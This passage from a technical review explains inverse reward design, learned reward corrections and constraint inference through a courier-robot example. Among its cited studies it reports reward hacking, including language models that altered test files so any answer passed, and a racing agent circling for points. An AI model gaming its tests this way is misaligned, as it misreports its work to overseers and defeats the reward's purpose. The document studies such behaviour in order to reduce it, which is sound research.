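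Mindermann and colleagues describe the same gap in a task with no map. Alice is writing a reward function for an assistant that buys plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a layover over a $7 direct one. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the assistant picks the direct flight, and she considers the reward function finished. The assistant never chose any of the overnight flights in her training set, so she didn't notice that she had forgotten to penalise them. IRD correctly treats her reward function as evidence only that the $7 flight was the best one available. Mindermann and colleagues remark that a person with only this information would also struggle to guess what she thinks of overnight flights.

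### A training map that contains the harm

The lava example is favourable to IRD because the training environment contains no lava. The courtyard case is similar if the designer wrote "minus 1 per minute" for a site with no courtyard, and IRD then leaves its prior over the penalty for a crossing unchanged. But the two cases differ if the designer wrote the rule for this site, with both routes on the map.

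Suppose there are two candidates for the true reward, and the designer could have written either. One has no cost for crossing, and the other has a cost of 4.2, the value that best fits the courier's runs when β is 1. If crossing truly has no cost, the stated rule produces a run worth −4 and the rule with the cost produces one worth −6, so the designer writes the stated rule with probability 0.88. If crossing truly costs 4.2, the stated rule's run is worth −8.2 and the other is still worth −6, so the probability of writing the stated rule falls to 0.10. Starting from even odds, IRD concludes that crossing is about nine times more likely to have no cost than to have a cost of 4.2.

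This conclusion follows from the assumption, under which a designer who knew the site and still wrote a rule that sends the robot across the courtyard probably looked at that behaviour and found it acceptable. The inference is sound if they did look, but not if they watched the delivery times on a screen and never learned who was sitting in the courtyard. Lowering β to 0.1, which represents a designer whose choices are weak evidence of what they want, reduces the factor from nine to about 1.2, but it also weakens every other inference from the stated reward. The ten human runs favour the penalty by nine million to one and would outweigh either factor. When nobody noticed a harm and there are no demonstrations, IRD can make the error worse because it counts the designer's oversight as approval.

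The analyst therefore has to know in detail which environment the designer had in mind. Adding a courtyard to the assumed training map is enough to make the analyst treat the missing term's absence as evidence against it, rather than remain uncertain about it.

### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to avoid calculating Z̃(w) exactly. One is to sample some alternative reward functions, find out what the robot would do under each, and add up the results. They found that it helped to include the candidate w itself among the alternatives:

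Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the behaviour that the i-th sampled reward function produces, and φ_w is the behaviour the robot would produce if the designer had written w. The analyst computes each φᵢ once and reuses it for every candidate, so each new candidate requires solving only one more planning problem, the one for φ_w.

The formula above comes from Hadfield-Menell's dissertation. Equation 3 in the paper differs from it in both the preprint and the proceedings version, and both differences appear to be misprints. In the preprint, the first term is w·φ_w with no exponential. In the lava example, the candidate with −5 for grass would then have a first term of −6 and a sum of exponentials below 0.01, which makes its likelihood negative. The proceedings version restores the exponential but omits β. This makes no difference when β is 1, but when β is 5 and the sample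 consists of the six reward functions in the example, the evidence for a high cost of grass falls from about 22,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Omitting β also means that a bonus for every run no longer cancels. The dissertation's version avoids both errors and agrees with the exact formula, though it is unclear from the papers which version the experiments used.

The dissertation also suggests why including the candidate helps. The largest term in a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum fairly well, and φ_w is by definition the behaviour that scores best under w. Suppose the sample contained only three reward functions, all sending the robot over the grass. For a candidate with −5 for grass, the sum would be 3 exp(−12), and dividing exp(−6) by it would give 134, which is too large to be a probability. If the sum includes the candidate's own best behaviour, the ratio cannot exceed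 1.

The other approximation adds up trajectories instead of reward functions:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

The likelihood is then exp(w·φ̃) divided by the integral, all raised to the power β. This equals the maximum-entropy likelihood of β demonstrations whose feature counts are φ̃. The analyst can therefore have the robot solve the training environment with the stated reward, record its average feature counts, and run ordinary IRL as if an expert had given β demonstrations with those counts. An analyst who trusts the designer more assumes more demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find this connection to IRL unsurprising, since in IRD a stated reward is taken as a claim about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

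Exact IRD compares the observed behaviour with what other reward functions would have produced, while the IRL version compares it with every trajectory the robot could have taken, including ones that no sensible reward would favour. In the lava example, the two methods agree when β is 1. When β is 5, the odds in favour of the high penalty for grass are about 22,000 to 1 under exact IRD and about 41,000 to 1 under the IRL version. Neither method learns anything about lava, because no trajectory on the training map crosses it.

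### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both approximations in Lavaland, their grid world of dirt, grass, target and lava cells. The true reward favoured reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass where possible and avoiding lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The researchers generated the maps randomly, but made neighbouring cells more likely to be of the same kind and penalised departures from these proportions, so that each test map had a similar amount of lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared robots that used IRD with one that took the stated reward literally.

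There were four conditions. The side-effect condition, in which the robot has a lava indicator, is the situation of the worked example.

In the sensor-conflict condition, two sensors each report whether a cell is grass, dirt or target. They always agree on the training map. The test map adds lava, which the first sensor reports as grass and the second reports as the target, so a stated reward that relies on the second sensor makes the lava attractive. If a is the weight on the first sensor's "target" reading and b is the weight on the second's, behaviour in training depends only on a + b, because the two readings are always equal. The stated reward with b = 1 and a = 0 is therefore exactly as probable as one with a = 1 and b = 0. The IRD robot, which plans cautiously, goes to the cell that both sensors identify as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this as a model of reward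 hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They compare it to a boat-racing game in which points normally go with winning, but the boat can collect more points by circling.

In the remaining conditions, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell instead of the indicators. The simulation draws these numbers from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. In the raw-observation condition, the designer takes 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target cells and fits a linear formula that predicts the intended rewards from the 50 numbers. In the classifier condition, described earlier, the designer attaches the rewards to a classifier's labels.

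The IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and the sensor-conflict conditions, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the avoidance as reliable. Results were similar with raw observations. No one had built a lava detector, but many linear formulas fit the three known terrains about equally well while giving lava different rewards, and some penalize it heavily. All the methods did worse in the classifier condition. The paper reports the results in bar charts, without percentages in the text. The vertical axis reaches 0.4 for the conditions with indicators and 0.8 for those without, which gives only a rough idea of how much harder the conditions without indicators were.

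The literal robot does badly with the classifier because the classifier is likely to label some lava as target. IRD does badly because the robot's training behaviour depends on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers, while the candidate true rewards are linear in those numbers. The inference has to find linear weights that reproduce the behaviour and also work out how uncertain those weights are. With raw observations, finding the weights is easy because the stated reward is linear in the same numbers.

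These experiments support a narrower claim than "IRD recovers the true reward". They measured only how often the robot entered lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. All the IRD robots planned for the worst case among several plausible rewards, so the comparison does not separate the effect of this caution from that of the posterior. The researchers did not test a robot that simply avoids any cell unlike those it met in training, which might have scored well. In the conditions with indicators, they drew the stated reward uniformly at random instead of having a designer choose it. A reviewer called the environments toy problems, suitable as a demonstration, and asked for a realistic task with a reward function from a human.

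Mindermann and colleagues tested plain IRD with only 10,000 candidate rewards, so they could calculate the posterior exactly and rule out approximation error as a cause of poor results. They then let the agent plan with the average reward over the posterior and measured how much true reward it lost in new environments. Plain IRD left too much uncertainty for the agent to do well there. An active version, in which a simulated designer chooses repeatedly from small sets of reward functions, did better after as few as five choices, even when the sets were random. Plain IRD therefore falls short because one stated reward shows which behaviour the designer considers best in training, but very little about how they would rank the others.

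### Limits of the model

IRD can recover the true reward only if its set of candidates contains that reward or a close approximation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as a key limitation, together with their use of linear rewards. The candidates do not have to be linear, however, because computing the likelihood requires only the value of a behaviour under each one. They can therefore be more complex than any reward the designer is able to write. In one experiment with the active version, Mindermann and colleagues inferred true rewards with hundreds of interaction terms from choices among linear rewards. The analyst must still be able to state a prior over these richer candidates and calculate with it.

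Planning takes most of the computation. With 1,000 sampled alternatives and 10,000 candidates, the sampling approximation requires solving 11,000 planning problems. This is feasible on a small grid but impractical for a robot that needs days of training to learn one policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using models of the agent that plan only approximately, or that learn to predict the outcome of planning. A reviewer had asked them to discuss the complexity of the approximations, but the published paper says little more than that planning is a bottleneck.

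The model of the designer may be the weakest part of the method. It treats mistakes as independent slips that become rarer the more true reward they lose in the training environment. People's oversights probably do not follow that pattern. A designer who never thinks about noise will leave it out of every reward function, however much noise the robot makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the model excludes such systematic errors and say they plan studies with human subjects. The tests by Mindermann and colleagues do not show whether the model fits people, because their simulated designer chooses by the same formula that the inference assumes.

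Designers also seldom write a reward function for a single environment. They try it in several and revise it until it works in all of them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) adapts IRD to this situation by asking the designer for a separate reward function for each of N training environments, each of which has to work only there. The method assumes that, given the true reward, the designer writes each one without regard to the others. The likelihoods then multiply:

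P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M̃₁) · … · P(w̃_N | w, M̃_N)

Including one map with lava can resolve the uncertainty about lava's weight that the other maps leave. Suppose the designer in the lava example also writes a reward function for a map like the test map, sees the robot drive through lava, and adds a penalty that makes it go around. If the alternative reward functions they could have written divide evenly between the two routes, the probability of a lava weight of −10 rises from one third to 0.98. But the designer has to think of lava to include such a map. The independence assumption is also doubtful for oversights, since a designer who forgets noise in one environment will probably forget it in the next. The product would then count the same omission N times as evidence that noise does not matter.

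Recent work still treats the stated reward as only an approximation, but has tended to replace the inference with other methods. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) discusses IRD as earlier work, but instead trains a policy to perform well across a set of plausible rewards, those that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one. Like choosing β, this requires judging how good the stated reward is, but it doesn't require a model of how the designer came to write it.

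*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a stated reward using human judgements. People compare trajectories from a policy trained on the stated reward with trajectories from a reference policy, and the algorithm changes the reward only for transitions that the stated reward wrongly valued highly. The paper argues that a few such corrections may be enough for near-optimal behaviour. For the courier robot, someone would compare a run across the courtyard with a run around it, and the algorithm would lower the reward for crossing if they preferred the longer way. This method gathers new evidence about the courtyard, whereas IRD has to work with whatever the designer considered when writing the stated reward.

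## Estimating the missing term from demonstrations

The rule "minus 1 per minute" provides no evidence for a penalty on crossing the courtyard, but the courier's ten runs do. An analyst can keep the stated reward as it is and use the runs to estimate only the missing penalty.

### A known reward plus unknown weights

Write the true reward of a trajectory as

R(ξ) = R̃(ξ) + θ·ψ(ξ)

R̃(ξ) is the stated reward, ψ(ξ) is a vector of counts of features that the designer gave no weight, and θ is the vector of their unknown weights. For the courier robot, R̃ is minus the number of minutes and ψ is the number of courtyard crossings, so θ is a single number, which is negative if crossing is bad.

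*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* points out that any true reward equals the stated reward plus some correction, so the split by itself assumes nothing. The choice of ψ does introduce assumptions, because the estimate can attribute the detours only to features in ψ.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a trajectory becomes

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β [R̃(ξ) + θ·ψ(ξ)]) / Z(θ)

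and the log-likelihood of n independent demonstrations is

L(θ) = β Σᵢ [R̃(ξᵢ) + θ·ψ(ξᵢ)] − n log Z(θ)

To find the best θ, we differentiate. The stated reward in the sum does not depend on θ, so it drops out and leaves β times the demonstrations' total counts of the further features. Z(θ) is a sum of exponentials, and the derivative of its logarithm is β times the average of ψ over all possible trajectories, weighted by their current probabilities. The gradient is therefore

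∂L/∂θ = nβ (ψ̄ − E_θ[ψ])

where ψ̄ is the average count in the demonstrations and E_θ[ψ] is the count the model predicts. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL uses the same difference, but here the fitting procedure applies it only to θ. The stated weights never move, though they still help to determine which trajectories the model predicts.

For the courier with β equal to 1 and no penalty, the model predicts a crossing in 88 per cent of runs, but crossings occur in only 10 per cent of the logged runs. The demonstrated rate minus the predicted rate is −0.78, so the weight on crossings has to fall. Moving it by five times the difference gives a penalty of 3.9 minutes, at which the model predicts crossings in 13 per cent of runs. The next two steps bring the penalty to 4.05 and 4.12, and it settles at 4.2, where the predicted and demonstrated rates agree. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so the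 procedure cannot get stuck at a lower peak.

Suppose the analyst had instead learned the whole reward from scratch, with unknown weights on both minutes and crossings. The ten runs determine only how much better going round is than crossing, which is ln 9, or 2.2. Weights of −1 on minutes and −4.2 on crossings fit this difference, but so do 0 and −2.2, which describe a courier who is indifferent to time, and +1.1 and 0, which describe one who likes long deliveries. On the 12-minute detour considered earlier, the courier with the stated weight on minutes would go round only about 2 per cent of the time, the indifferent one 90 per cent of the time, and the one who likes long deliveries almost always. Keeping the stated weight rules out the last two couriers and makes the missing penalty for a crossing equivalent to 4.2 minutes.

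Estimating only the correction also takes less data if the correction is simpler than the full reward, as a single courtyard penalty is. But errors in the stated reward carry over into the estimate. If the courier really lost 2 points per minute, the same ten runs would imply a penalty of 6.2 points per crossing.

### How β changes the estimate

The penalty is 4.2 minutes only if β is 1. Any other positive β fits the ten runs just as well with a penalty of 2 + (ln 9)/β, which is 3.1 minutes if β is 2.

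Choices with known costs can settle β, as in the 50 calibration deliveries described earlier. The courier took the route that was 2 minutes shorter 44 times and the longer one 6 times. The model gives odds of exp(2β), so

β = ½ ln(44/6) ≈ 1.00

and the courtyard penalty is about 4.2 minutes, provided the courier is equally careful there.

The estimate is still rough. Fifty calibration runs give a 95 per cent interval for β of about 0.61 to 1.48, which corresponds to penalties between 3.5 and 5.6 minutes if the nine-to-one split is exact. But the split comes from only ten runs, which are consistent with penalties from 2.5 to 7.1 minutes even with β fixed at 1. The analyst would probably learn more from further courtyard runs than from further calibration.

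If the courier takes the detour on all ten trips, the estimated penalty has no upper limit. The demonstrations contain no crossings, but the expected number is above zero for every finite penalty, so the gradient never reaches zero. With β at 1, the likelihood is 0.35 for a penalty of 4.2 and 0.997 for a penalty of 10, and it keeps approaching 1 as the penalty grows. An absolute ban on crossing fits at least as well as any finite penalty. The data still give a lower bound, because a penalty below about 3 minutes would produce ten detours in a row less than 5 per cent of the time.

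A prior keeps the estimate finite. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian prior centred on the stated reward, so the most probable correction maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. If the prior for the courtyard cost has a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the estimate from nine detours in ten falls only from 4.2 to 4.0 minutes. With ten detours in ten, the prior mostly determines the estimate, which is 5.7 minutes with the same standard deviation and 7.0 minutes with a standard deviation of 10.

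### Several tasks with one missing term

Even if β is known, the ten runs cannot show that the courier minds crossing the courtyard. Suppose the way round passes the post room, where the courier likes to stop for a chat. Every run that avoids the courtyard then passes the post room, so a bonus of 4.2 for passing the post room fits the log just as well as a penalty of 4.2 for crossing the courtyard. A second delivery job between other buildings might offer a detour that avoids both places. If the courier takes that detour too, the bonus no longer explains the behaviour.

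The jobs can have different goals, with one stated reward counting minutes and another counting spilled soup. The analyst adds each job's stated reward to the same unknown term and sums the gradients over the jobs, so θ has to account for whatever the stated rewards leave unexplained in the demonstrations. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the same sum of a known task reward and an unknown reward that a person brings to every task, and shows that changing the task reward can progressively narrow the bounds on the unknown reward.

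Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with a simulated robot arm in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*. They argue that it is fairly easy to write a reward for a household robot's specific task, such as mopping a floor, but harder to write one for how it should behave during any task, such as handling delicate objects with care, saving electricity and closing cupboard doors. They call the reward for this shared behavior the common-sense reward, and they assume that the task reward is known exactly.

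In their method, a neural network f takes the place of θ·ψ, so nobody has to list the further features. Calculating the predicted counts exactly would mean training a new policy after every update, which is too slow for a robot arm. Glazer and colleagues instead use adversarial IRL, which trains a policy and a discriminator in turns. The discriminator estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy:

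D = exp(r̄ + f) / (exp(r̄ + f) + π(a | s))

Here r̄ is the known task reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Training raises f where the expert's steps differ from the policy's, and the policy then learns to earn more of r̄ + f. Each task has its own policy, but all tasks share f. Early in training f is close to random, so the researchers give it little weight in the policy's reward until the policy starts to succeed at the task.

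They wrote two common-sense rewards so they could compare the learned term with the correct one. One rewarded moving a point on the arm at a speed of 0.8, and the other rewarded keeping the overall size of each action near 3. They trained simulated experts on the sum of the task reward and one of these terms.

With one task and 60,000 expert trajectories, the policy trained alongside f learned to match the expert's speed. The researchers then trained a new policy from scratch on the task reward plus the finished f. It did not reach the right speed, even on the same task with the same target position. The correlation between the learned and true speed rewards was 0.18. The method would have seemed successful if judged by how well the first policy imitated the expert.

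Glazer and colleagues trace this to the alternating training. The discriminator only has to distinguish the expert from the current policy. The policy reaches the right behaviour by following a long series of changing rewards, and the last of them would not necessarily lead a new policy to the same behaviour. The exact gradient in the courier example avoids this problem because the analyst recalculates the predicted behaviour from the current reward at every step.

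More variety in the demonstrations improved the learned reward. When the experts performed one task with five different target positions, new policies reached 82 to 93 per cent of the right speed on other positions in the same task, but only 20 to 50 per cent on other tasks. The action-size term showed the same pattern, with 90 to 92 per cent on the same task and 43 to 63 per cent on others, although that term does not depend on the state of the world.

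Finally, the researchers used experts on six tasks with five target positions each and trained a new policy on a task that f had never been fitted to. The learned rewards for speed and action size now had correlations of 0.88 and 0.81 with the true ones.

| Reward for the new policy | Speed (target 0.8) | Task success | Action size (target 3) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward plus the true shared term | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
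| Task reward alone | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward plus the learned shared term | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Whole reward learned for each task | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The last row is a version without the known task reward. It did worst on every measure, even though it also received expert demonstrations of the new task. This is the study's most direct evidence for keeping the stated reward fixed.

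The experiments leave out much of what makes a missing term hard to find. The two common-sense rewards are simple and apply in the same way to every task, the experts were trained on exactly the sum that the method assumes, and the task rewards contained no errors. A courier who always keeps to the left out of habit, for example, would do so on every job, so the shared term would include a preference for the left, and adding more jobs would not remove it.

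### Learned corrections from preferences

Some recent methods learn the correction from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Someone looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, and the probability of picking τ₁ over τ₂ is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

This is the maximum-entropy model for a choice between two options with β equal to 1, so the courier's log has the form of ten such comparisons. Unlike a demonstrator, the person giving the answers doesn't have to be able to do the task.

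*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a neural network g to the stated reward and fits it to comparisons. The comparisons alone do not determine g. If someone prefers the run round the courtyard, g could lower the reward for crossing or raise the reward for walking round buildings, and a robot with the second correction might take detours where there is no courtyard. The fitting procedure therefore penalises two kinds of change:

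- any correction to either trajectory when the stated reward already ranks the pair correctly;
- any correction to the preferred trajectory when the stated reward ranks the pair wrongly.

Only the reduction for the trajectory that the person rejected remains. This suits stated rewards that are too high, as when the designer forgot a harm. Both penalties shrink over successive rounds, so enough comparisons can still produce a positive correction.

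One run in each comparison comes from a reference policy, which might be an older system or a rough imitation of human behaviour. This also matters, because if the robot supplied both runs and always crossed the courtyard, no answer could reveal a penalty for crossing.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated problems: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and a small gardening grid. For the pandemic, they used the same stated reward as Pan and colleagues, which left out political cost. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four problems, and it usually needed fewer comparisons. The alternatives included learning the whole reward from comparisons. When the researchers replaced the special fitting procedure with an ordinary one, the results became less stable and scored lower on the true reward in every environment.

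These results come from three training runs per method, and a computer generated all the preferences from the true reward. In the insulin problem, a policy trained for longer on the repaired reward eventually did worse on the true reward, so the repaired reward could still be exploited.

Cao and colleagues use the same sum for robot control. Their stated reward is either written by a person or a language model, or learned from demonstrations with IRL. In a button-pressing task, they first learned a reward from demonstrations. When they then adjusted the same network using preferences, the robot's success rate stalled at 20 per cent. When they instead froze the demonstration reward and learned a separate correction, the success rate reached 100 per cent. Keeping a fixed stated reward also helped when some preferences were wrong. With 10 per cent of the preferences reversed, a hand-written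 reward with a correction succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, against 16 per cent for a method with no stated reward. With 15 per cent reversed, the figures were 46 and 2.3 per cent.

Most of the preferences were again simulated, but in one experiment five volunteers gave 400 answers about a robot opening a window. The version with a stated reward learned faster and succeeded more often.

This is better evidence about learning speed than about forgotten harms, because the stated rewards were mostly partial descriptions of the task, such as the distance from the robot's hand to an object, and the correction supplied the rest. The correction may also do more than add a missing term. The correcting network receives the stated reward as an input, so it can learn to undo it. When the researchers reversed the sign of the stated reward, the robot still reached a success rate of 100 per cent. The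 ability to undo the stated reward helps when that reward is bad, but the network may also be rewriting parts that were right.

Cao and colleagues keep the correction between −1 and 1 at each step, instead of using the squared penalty, and rescale the stated reward to a similar size. A harm that ought to outweigh everything else in the reward might need a larger correction than this allows.

Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, replace the human judge with a vision-language model that compares videos of the robot. A language model writes the stated part of the reward as code, and a second network learns a correction from the video comparisons. Ni and colleagues choose the code that agrees best with those comparisons, because choosing by success rate alone can reward the wrong behavior. In a hammering task, for example, it can produce a robot that reliably drives in the nail but hits it with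 the handle. They report better results than earlier methods on ten simulated tasks and five real ones. But the correction can cover only behavior that the vision-language model detects and ranks lower, so the reward still omits anything that neither the designer nor the model accounts for.

### Corrections for language models

Developers often train language models with a reward that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. What the check leaves out is the manner in which the model passes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, learn this from examples of good answers. As in adversarial IRL, a discriminator learns to distinguish the examples from the model's own output, but its score multiplies the stated reward instead of adding to it:

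reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

where D is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from the examples.

In a bug-fixing task, the examples were repairs by human programmers. A model trained on the tests alone rewrote whole programs, although its instructions said not to. Adding the discriminator raised the share of correct repairs from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits about as small as the human ones.

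A second task resembles a forgotten prohibition more closely. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, then return its solution with the test file, which it could alter so that anything passed. The researchers counted an answer as cheating if it passed the altered tests but failed the original ones. Some models first imitated the examples and then trained on the tests, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation. Their cheating rate was above 96 per cent at every penalty strength tried. The discriminator reduced it to 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Another language model had written the examples, and about a tenth of them contained the same trick. The method therefore tolerates some bad demonstrations, though the researchers do not claim that it always prevents cheating.

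They also tried adding D to the stated reward. This made little difference to bug fixing but did much worse on the number task. An answer that cheats gets 1 from the altered tests even if the discriminator scores it 0 as a certain fake, while an honest wrong answer gets at most 1, so cheating is never worse than failing honestly. A heavier weight on D would remove this advantage, but someone would have to choose the weight, just as the courier's analyst has to choose β. Multiplying by D avoids that choice, but the lowest possible reward is then zero, which is also the reward for failing. The formula therefore can't penalize a harmful answer more than a failure to do the task.

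The discriminator also needs suitable features. When it was given whole stories in a creative-writing task, it relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short during training. Using summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised rewards. Damani and colleagues judge their method by the model it trains and do not train a new model on the finished discriminator. It is therefore unknown whether the discriminator would pass the test that the single-task reward failed in the robot-arm study.

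In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) start with no stated reward and learn a whole one from demonstrations, using eight named features of a response that include helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. Because the features are named, an analyst can see what the reward favours. The researchers took a model that had already imitated 4,000 demonstrations and trained it further to maximise either the learned reward or the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. With the learned reward, a judge preferred its answers to those of the original model in 85.8 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, up from 79 per cent for imitation alone. Training on the average lowered the figure to 73.8 per cent, so the weights learned from the demonstrations mattered as well as the features.

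The learned reward was better at recognising demonstrations than at ranking a model's answers. It scored a random demonstration above a random model response 83 per cent of the time for responses aimed at adults, and 91 per cent for those aimed at children. But when Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 answers from one model, the judge preferred the pick to another of the 16 in only 58 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties. They suspect the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much.

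## Inferring prohibitions that the stated reward does not mention

If the courier goes round the courtyard on all ten trips, an outright ban fits at least as well as any finite penalty. To model a ban, the analyst leaves the stated reward unchanged, so crossing still scores −4, but removes crossing from the routes the courier may take. A finite penalty is the better model when people weigh the harm against time, and a ban when the rule holds however long the detour is.

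A ban and a large penalty can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. If roadworks lengthened the way round to 20 minutes, a courier with a β of 1 and a 10-minute penalty would cross in more than 99 per cent of runs, but one who obeys a ban would never cross.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some safety requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians, are more natural as bans than as penalties. They call a ban a constraint, and use the term for anything that a general model permits but the real situation does not. For example, a general model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to accelerate faster than 4 m/s². The method treats legal and physical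 limits alike, so it would infer the same ban if the porter had kept the gate locked for all ten runs.

### How a ban changes the likelihood

Scobee and Sastry start from the maximum-entropy model with the stated reward R̃ and add a set of bans C:

P(ξ | C) = exp(β R̃(ξ)) · 1[ξ obeys C] / Z(C)

The factor 1[ξ obeys C] is 1 for a permitted trajectory and 0 for any other, and Z(C) sums the exponentials over permitted trajectories only. The stated reward is fixed, so a demonstration has the same numerator under every set of bans that permits it. Bans can therefore make the demonstrations D more probable only by shrinking Z(C), which means removing trajectories that the stated reward made likely. The best set of bans is

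C\* = argmax P₀(trajectories that C excludes), subject to C excluding no trajectory in D

where P₀ is the probability under the stated reward with no bans. If C removes a share p of the probability, each demonstration becomes 1/(1 − p) times as probable.

Under the stated reward, the courier has an 88 per cent chance of crossing on each run and a 12 per cent chance of going round. If the courier goes round on all ten runs, the probability of the whole log is about 6 in 10 billion. A ban on crossing is consistent with all ten runs and makes going round certain, which raises the probability of the log to 1.

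In the actual log, the courier crossed once, on the tenth run. A ban would make that run impossible and give the whole log a probability of zero, so the method rejects the ban no matter how many more detours are logged. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a ban only if every demonstration respects it. The analyst could delete the tenth run as a mistake, but that would assume the ban exists, which is what the analyst is trying to infer.

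### Adding bans one at a time

If the analyst allows any combination of bans, the best fit forbids everything the demonstrator did not happen to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only bans on a single state, action or feature, and add them with a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time:

1. For each candidate ban, calculate the probability that a run under the current model would break it at least once.
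2. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks.
3. Find the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. If it improves the fit by more than a chosen threshold, add it, recalculate the model and repeat. Otherwise stop.

They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution over trajectories matches the observed one and grows as they move apart:

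D(P_obs ‖ P_C) = Σ P_obs(ξ) ln [P_obs(ξ) / P_C(ξ)]

A ban that removes a share p of the current probability lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p). Scobee and Sastry stop the algorithm when the best remaining ban would lower the divergence by less than 0.1, which means it would remove less than about 9.5 per cent of the predicted runs.

Suppose the site had two more routes, a 5-minute one through the car park and a 9-minute one through the basement, and the courier still always took the 6-minute way round. The algorithm would work as follows.

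| Best remaining ban | Share of predicted runs removed | Fall in divergence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 66% | 1.09 | Add |
| Car park | 72% | 1.28 | Add |
| Basement | 5% | 0.05 | Stop |

A rule against the basement may well exist, but the courier had little reason to go there anyway, so avoiding it is hardly evidence.

Choosing bans greedily can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two greedy bans remove at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair could remove. For any number of bans, the figure is at least 63 per cent.

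They chose the KL divergence because the probability of a log falls with every run added to it, even if the runs are all alike. The drawback is that the rule doesn't depend on how much evidence there is. On the original two-route site, the algorithm would ban the courtyard after one logged detour just as it would after ten, although a courier who cared only about minutes would take that detour 12 per cent of the time.

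In a simulated experiment, an agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one bottom corner to the other, moving in any of eight directions and trying to take a short path. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred bans on a feature, an action and states, in that order. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move anyway. False bans became more common with fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could fit the data closely even though many of its bans were wrong.

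In the second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and first learned a reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so any new ban reflected a change from that behaviour. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It banned only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but its bans made all of those squares unlikely to be visited. It also banned three free squares.

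### Random outcomes

When actions have uncertain results, a strict ban on a state can forbid too much. Suppose that on icy days, a courier who walks along the edge of a courtyard has a 10 per cent chance of sliding into it. If a ban on the courtyard means "no chance of entering", it also forbids the edge, and a demonstration that uses the edge rules out the ban.

McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, use chance constraints instead. For each forbidden state x, these limit the probability that any single action leads there:

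P(next state = x | s, a) ≤ ψ(x)

ψ ranges from 0, a strict ban, to 1, no ban. The algorithm uses the lowest ψ that permits every demonstration and leaves at least one permitted action wherever x is within reach. For the icy courtyard, ψ is 0.1 if the edge was the riskiest path the courier took. McPherson and colleagues also replace the maximum-entropy model with maximum causal entropy, so that the model does not treat chance outcomes as the demonstrator's choices.

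The researchers tested the algorithm on 100 simulated demonstrations in a grid where one move in ten went in a random direction. According to the main text, the algorithm recovered the true bans in five steps. But according to the caption to the results, the fifth ban was correct, the sixth was wrong, and the algorithm failed to find true bans outside the area the demonstrations covered. The researchers fixed every ψ at 0.25, so the test is not evidence that the method can learn how much risk a person accepts.

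### Too many states to list

A robot with continuous joint angles has no finite list of states to try banning one by one. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list with a neural network ζ that gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The product of these numbers along a trajectory takes the place of 1[ξ obeys C]. The gradient of the log-likelihood for the network's parameters is then

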